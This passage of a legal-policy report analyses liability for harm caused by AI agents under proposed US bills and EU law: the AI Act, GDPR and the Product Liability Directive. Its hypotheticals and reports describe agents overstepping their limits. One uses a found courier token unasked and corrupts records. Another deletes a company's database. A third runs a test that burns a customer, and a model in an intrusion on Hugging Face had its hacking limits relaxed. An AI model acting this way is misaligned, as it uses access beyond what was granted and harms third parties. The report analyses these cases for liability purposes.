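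It also makes a defect easier to prove. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that a court could infer a defect without knowing exactly what it was, if that kind of accident ordinarily results from a defect and this one was not caused solely by something else. This would meet part of the Future of Life Institute's complaint about hidden evidence while still requiring a defect in the product.

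A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) adds that a deployer could ask to leave the case if the developer is available and able to pay. That protects small businesses, but it would also protect a deployer that gave an agent far too much access, since carelessly granting access is neither a modification nor an intentional misuse. The deployer might still face an ordinary negligence claim under state law.

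Bexis (2025), writing on a blog by lawyers who defend drug and device makers, objects that the bill's findings seem to rest on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet found anyone liable. The criticism is fair, though legislators don't usually wait for verdicts before changing the law.

The Hawley–Murphy bill would add a negligence standard only for models' hacking skills, making a developer liable if it failed to put reasonable limits on them. This is directly relevant to the Hugging Face intrusion, in which OpenAI had deliberately relaxed such limits for a test. A court would have to decide whether relaxing them is reasonable when the purpose is to measure the danger, which might depend on how well the laboratory had isolated the test.

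Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act comes closest to Weil's position, because developers could be held liable even if they took reasonable care. The objection about deployments that developers can't control also applies most strongly to this proposal, unless the final text reduces the developer's share of liability when a deployer was careless.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is mostly about competition. According to the draft summary (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), the bill would let agents openly and securely access online platforms, require them to be loyal to their users and restrict commercial use of the users' data. If enacted, it could reverse the result in *Amazon v. Perplexity* for agents that identify themselves. By September, Warner had also introduced a bill, possibly a later version of the AI AGENT Act, that would have the FTC set up independent bodies to vet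 companies that sell agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### One found credential under each rule

Suppose the refund shop operates in California. Its agent can't confirm when a coffee machine arrived, so it searches the shop's files and finds a token for a courier company's internal system. The courier had emailed the token to the shop by mistake, and an employee had saved it. Although nobody told it to use the token, the agent logs in, tries to correct the delivery date and corrupts a day's delivery records. The courier spends $80,000 on repairs and refunds.

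| Rule | Whom the courier could pursue | What would decide the claim |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA | Probably nobody | No person intended the access |
| Negligence, with AB 316 | The shop first, then perhaps the product maker or developer | Whether someone was careless and could have foreseen the harm |
| AI LEAD Act | The developer | Whether an agent that uses any token it finds is defective |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Probably nobody | Using a found token takes no hacking skill |
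| CLAIM Act draft | The developer | Whether the model caused the harm |
| AI AGENT Act draft | Probably nobody | The courier is not the agent's user |

The courier has much hope only under negligence law, the AI LEAD Act and the CLAIM Act. The Hawley–Murphy bill may not cover this case because almost any model that can send a web request can present a token. A developer could remove every advanced hacking skill from the model without preventing the loss. The bill might cover the case if courts read "hacking" to include any use of another person's credential.

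In a negligence claim, AB 316 would stop the shop from saying that the agent had acted alone. The shop could still say that the courier sent the token, which is an argument about shared fault. If a jury put 60% of the blame on the shop, 20% on the maker of the agent product and 20% on the courier, the courier would recover:

80,000 × (1 − 0.20) = 64,000 dollars

California generally lets a claimant collect all its financial losses from any one liable defendant. The shop might have to pay the full 64,000 dollars and then try to recover 16,000 from the product maker, whose contract may cap what it owes. But the economic loss rule would again be an obstacle for the courier, unless it could show that the corrupted records were damaged property.

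The AI LEAD Act would move the claim to the developer, which could be the company that trained the model or the one that built the agent. Trying any credential it comes across could plausibly be a design defect in an agent, since a safer version would use only the credentials assigned to it. But the courier and Hugging Face might not be able to sue, because both are companies and, according to the Senate committee's summary, the bill would give the right to sue to attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals.

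Under the CLAIM Act, the courier would not need to prove that anyone was careless. The developer's best defence would be that the shop's saved token, not the model, caused the loss. If that failed, the developer would have to pay the courier, but might try to recover the money from the shop by contract.

The courier would also have to find out whose agent had used the token. Its log would contain a valid credential and perhaps an address at a cloud provider. By 16 July, Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions but still could not identify the model. A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would have NIST write standards within a year for identifying agents and the people behind them. Axios reports that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but that the bill would put pressure on companies bidding for new federal contracts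 to meet them.

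## European Union law on logs, oversight and defective software

European Union law makes some records compulsory, whereas the American bill on identifying agents would rely mostly on voluntary standards. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires automatic logs and human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The revised Product Liability Directive makes software manufacturers strictly liable for certain kinds of harm and requires courts to presume a defect if a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. Data protection law restricts important decisions that software makes alone.

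### When a workflow is high-risk

The Act classes an AI system as high-risk in two situations. In the first, the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, that an outside body must assess under EU safety law, as with many medical devices. In the second, the system's intended purpose appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

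A refund for a coffee machine falls in none of these areas, so the refund workflow would not normally be high-risk. Tools like Workday's would be high-risk because the list includes recruitment. Cigna's claim checks probably would not be, because the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, classify risk assessment and pricing for health insurance as high-risk but not claim checks. In addition, the Act covers only software that infers its outputs from its inputs, which a fixed list of billing codes probably doesn't do.

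The draft assesses a workflow as a whole. Suppose a bank uses one model to extract figures from loan applications, a second to score the applicants and a rules engine to reject those with low scores. The extraction step alone might be exempt as a narrow procedural task, but its output feeds a credit decision, so the Commission would treat the combination as one high-risk system. The draft expressly applies this approach to agents that work together.

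Adding an approval gate would not change the classification. Besides narrow procedural tasks, the exemptions cover preparatory work, improvements to finished human work, and checks for departures from past decisions. A system that recommends a result in a particular case does more than prepare the decision, even if an employee makes the final decision. No exemption applies to a listed system that profiles people. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

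### Who owes each duty

Under the Act, the "provider" is the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. In most workflows this is the maker of the agent product.

| Duty | Who owes it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logging (Article 12) | Provider | A system that can record events throughout its lifetime |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Provider | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its results and stop it |
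| Keeping logs (Article 19) | Provider, for logs under its control | A period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| Keeping logs (Article 26) | Deployer, for logs under its control | The same |
| Safe use (Article 26) | Deployer | Follow the instructions; assign trained people with authority to oversee the system; monitor it; suspend it and report if it appears dangerous; tell people when it helps make listed decisions about them |

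The logging duty requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, but the Act lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's unfinished compliance notes, wrongly presents those fields as the minimum for every high-risk system. A bank that copied the list would record who checked a match against a database, which would do little to explain why it refused a loan.

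*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even good technical logs are not enough when people and AI share the work, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercised. The insurers' hurried sign-offs, described earlier, fit that argument.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight to be effective, and it mentions the tendency to trust a system's output too readily. But the provider can only design the stop button and the review screen. The deployer decides how many cases each employee must handle in an hour, so a well-designed screen doesn't guarantee a careful review.

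Logs may also be split between the two companies. If the agent runs on the provider's servers and the payment system belongs to the shop, each company has only part of the record and is required to keep only the logs it controls. Their contract should therefore specify who can obtain the other's logs, and how quickly.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Annex III uses had been due to comply by August 2026, according to National Law Review. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one standard for high-risk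 systems, on quality management. Most systems already in use when the rules start will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly.

Regulators will be able to fine a company up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaching these duties. The Act gives victims no right to compensation, so they have to rely on other laws.

### A score can be a decision

Data protection law already applies to many of the same workflows. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and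 contest the decision.

In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the duty to explain would fall only on the bank, which lacked the information that SCHUFA held.

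Suppose the refund shop also lets customers pay for expensive machines in instalments. An outside company's model scores each applicant from 0 to 1,000, and the shop's rules engine refuses anyone below 600. Because the refusal depends only on the score, the scoring company is making an automated decision under the SCHUFA ruling. The shop's refusal is also an automated decision, because Article 22 applies whether or not the software uses AI. Each company therefore has its own duties and can't shift them to the other.

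The same scoring system would be high-risk under the European Commission's draft, which covers credit scores even when a different company uses them to make the decision.

If an employee reviewed the refusals but almost always upheld them, the scoring company would probably still be making a decision, unless there was evidence that the employee considered other information and was free to disagree.

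A fraud score that blocks a 140-euro refund has the same structure, but it might fall outside Article 22 because losing 140 euros may not affect most people as significantly as losing access to credit. Closing the customer's account because of the score would be legally riskier for the shop, especially if the customer depended on the account.

In 2025 the Court considered the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after a credit check. It held that the person is entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company used their data to reach the result, and that a formula alone isn't enough. To give such an explanation, the shop and the scoring company would need records of the applicant's data, the score and the 600-point threshold as they stood on the day of the decision.

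### Software as a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and expressly covers software. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

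The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Some summaries use the original wording, "after 9 December", which was corrected in May 2026. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it as part of a business.

In the refund workflow, the agent's maker would be the main defendant. The model developer could be liable as the manufacturer of a component if the model made the agent defective. It would have a defence if the fault lay in the agent's design, for example because the maker had given the model unrestricted access to tools. A shop that only uses an agent it bought is not a manufacturer, but a shop becomes one if it builds an agent for its own use, sells another company's agent under its own brand, or substantially modifies an agent without the maker's consent and puts it into use.

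The manufacturer owes the same amount even if another company also contributed to the harm, but it can owe less if the injured person was careless. Contract terms can't limit the injured person's claim, so caps like those in Cursor's and Railway's terms would be no defence. The companies can still settle among themselves who bears the final cost.

For most products, a manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. A software manufacturer can't use this defence if it still controls the software and the defect comes from an update or from a missing safety update. This matters for agents because the manufacturer may replace the underlying model several times a year.

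The manufacturer may also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. Member states can remove this defence in some circumstances. Finland excludes it, while Germany generally keeps it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The defence could matter for agents that behave in ways no existing test would have revealed.

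### The cost of a missing log

A claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court also presumes that an established defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. The defendant can rebut both presumptions.

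This duty covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, but a company that never kept a log would gain little by saying it had nothing to withhold. The court can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but faces excessive technical difficulty in proving it, and a missing log adds to that difficulty. For a high-risk system, the absence of logging may breach the AI Act, and breaching a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered also leads to a presumption of defect. The company would then have to rebut the presumption without the evidence a log would have provided.

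For example, suppose ten people each claim 20,000 euros from the maker of an agent, the agent caused only three of their injuries, and the presumptions apply to all ten claims. With reliable logs, the maker could defeat seven claims and pay 60,000 euros. Without them, it might pay the full 200,000. The logs would need to be accurate, since a ledger like the one in the clinical research pipeline could wrongly indicate that a component did not cause the harm.

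Keeping logs for six months may satisfy the AI Act but be too short a period for liability claims. An injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Claims can normally be made until ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. Data protection law does not allow a company to keep every complaint for a decade just in case, but the company could keep records of versions, permissions and tool calls for longer and remove names and addresses earlier.

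Reed Smith points out that a court may require a company to hand over its records and organise them into an understandable form. Messages with in-house lawyers are not privileged in many member states, so a company that relied on its legal department to keep bias or safety tests confidential, as Workday did successfully with lawyers in California, could find that harder in Europe.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

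Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. About four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had draft laws, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

Germany has since joined the first group. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced a parliamentary vote for 8 October, and a press release from that week, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirms that the law passed. The law covers apps, software and AI from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria was late. Five days before the deadline, its government had consulted on a draft but had not yet sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

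The delay matters because a consumer can't normally sue a company under the directive itself. In a country that hasn't passed a law to implement it, courts must interpret the existing rules in line with the directive as far as the wording allows, and the consumer might be able to claim against the state for failing to implement it. Both routes are slower and less certain than a claim under the new rules.

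### A burned customer and a deleted database

Suppose the shop sells internet-connected coffee machines, and in 2027 it buys a newly released agent that can test them remotely. A customer writes that her machine arrived cracked, but the agent starts a heating test anyway. Hot water burns her hand and ruins her own 300-euro tablet. She has 2,000 euros in medical costs and loses 3,000 euros in earnings.

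Suppose a coding agent deletes the database of a European company that makes car rental software, as happened to PocketOS. The company loses 80,000 euros in income and repair costs.

| Question | Burned customer | Software company |
|---|---|---|
| Can the claimant use the directive? | Yes, as a natural person | No, because it is a company |
| Does the harm count? | Yes: injury, personal property and the resulting losses | No: business data and lost income |
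| Who could have to pay? | The agent maker, and perhaps the model developer | Nobody under the directive |
| Can a contract cap the claim? | No | Often, within the limits of national law |
| How does the claimant get the logs? | Court order, with a presumption if the defendant withholds them | Contract or ordinary national procedure |

The customer could claim 5,300 euros, plus compensation for pain if national law allows it. Under the 1985 rules she could not have claimed for the tablet, because they excluded the first 500 euros of property damage. Januschewsky notes that this threshold has gone. Another party's contribution does not reduce what the agent maker owes her, so it wouldn't matter that a courier had cracked the machine. If she had ignored a clear warning to unplug the machine, the court could award her less.

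Her case would probably depend on the log. If it showed that the agent had read the word "cracked" and then started the test, the defect would be fairly obvious. If it showed that she had started the heating cycle herself, the agent maker could defeat the claim. The AI Act would probably not have required this log, because Annex III does not list remote testing of coffee machines and such machines rarely need assessment by an outside body. For many ordinary workflows, the risk of a product liability claim will be a stronger reason to keep logs than the AI Act.

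The software company meets none of the conditions. Even a sole trader, who is a natural person, couldn't claim for the data if any of it was used professionally. Consumers can't claim for purely financial loss either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive's protection against injury with the position of JPMorgan's customers, who bear the losses that the bank's AI agent causes them. In the refund workflow, a customer who wrongly lost 140 euros would have to rely on her contract with the shop.

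### What the withdrawn proposal leaves to national law

The software company would have to sue for breach of contract or negligence under national law, and the result could depend on the country. German law generally does not compensate purely financial losses caused by negligence unless the claim is based on a contract, while French law has no such general bar.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 to make claims based on fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused the AI's harmful output. Companies as well as consumers could have used these rules. The proposal would not have made anyone strictly liable, and a company in Germany would still have had to show a kind of loss that German law compensates.

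The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued about reviving it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members wanted a new liability law, which the Green member Kim van Sparrentak said should cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led work on the Digital Omnibus, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

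Kokalari's answer is incomplete, because the AI Act penalises companies but does not compensate the people they harm. It also exempts most testing of AI systems before release. If the Hugging Face intrusion had damaged a European company, that company could not have claimed compensation under the Product Liability Directive either, however dangerous the test was. A law that covered testing could fill that gap.

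### Agents whose purpose changes after release

The AI Act depends heavily on a system's intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. *Mind The Gap* (2026) calls this dependence a foundational flaw, because an agent combines tools in ways that nobody programmed. It also argues that the Act's two main roles, provider and deployer, don't make clear who is responsible when several components together produce unexpected behaviour.

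*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) is more optimistic, pointing out that classification depends on the area in which an agent works, not on how it is built. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk whether it follows the same five steps every time or chooses new ones for each applicant. This answers the complaint about unpredictable steps well, but it helps less when the agent starts doing a different job.

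Suppose a manager at the refund shop gives the customer-service agent access to personnel files and asks it to recommend which warehouse workers to dismiss. The Act lists managing workers as a high-risk use, so the agent now has a high-risk purpose, even though its code and model haven't changed. Under Article 25, a business that gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. The shop would then have to produce the technical documentation and complete the formal assessment that the Act requires of a software manufacturer. It isn't certain that a single request would be enough to trigger these duties, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

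Whether an agent counts as high-risk also depends on what its provider said about it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes it as unsettled whether a provider can avoid high-risk status just by stating a harmless purpose. The European Commission's draft would make this harder by treating an agent as high-risk from the start if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising showed the agent sorting job applications.

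Under the draft, the maker of a general office agent would therefore have the provider's duties if it had not ruled out using the agent for dismissals. If the maker had clearly ruled this out, the shop would probably have those duties instead. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls the approach a very significant expansion, because it could bring the makers and users of ordinary chatbots and agents under the high-risk rules. Makers may respond with long lists of forbidden uses, which would protect the makers more than the warehouse workers.

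Adding a tool or changing a model can also mean that a high-risk system needs a new assessment. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that this is required when the provider did not plan for the change and it could affect the system's compliance. A provider can plan for some changes, such as replacing one model with another that passes the same tests, but can't easily plan for a tool that a deployer connects two years later. The Product Liability Directive has a simpler rule for such changes, under which the manufacturer stays responsible for its software as long as the software is under its control.

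EU politicians disagree about whether the Act needs changing. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the interviewer reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has repeatedly called the Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute replies that several members of the European Parliament see gaps that leave people and businesses unprotected when AI companies' experiments go wrong. Virkkunen may be right about regulators' powers over the largest models, which they have been able to use since August 2026. Nobody can yet test her claim for workflows, because the high-risk duties have not started.

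The shop does not have to wait for an answer. Whoever grants the refund agent new access, for instance to the personnel files, could first check whether Annex III lists the new use.
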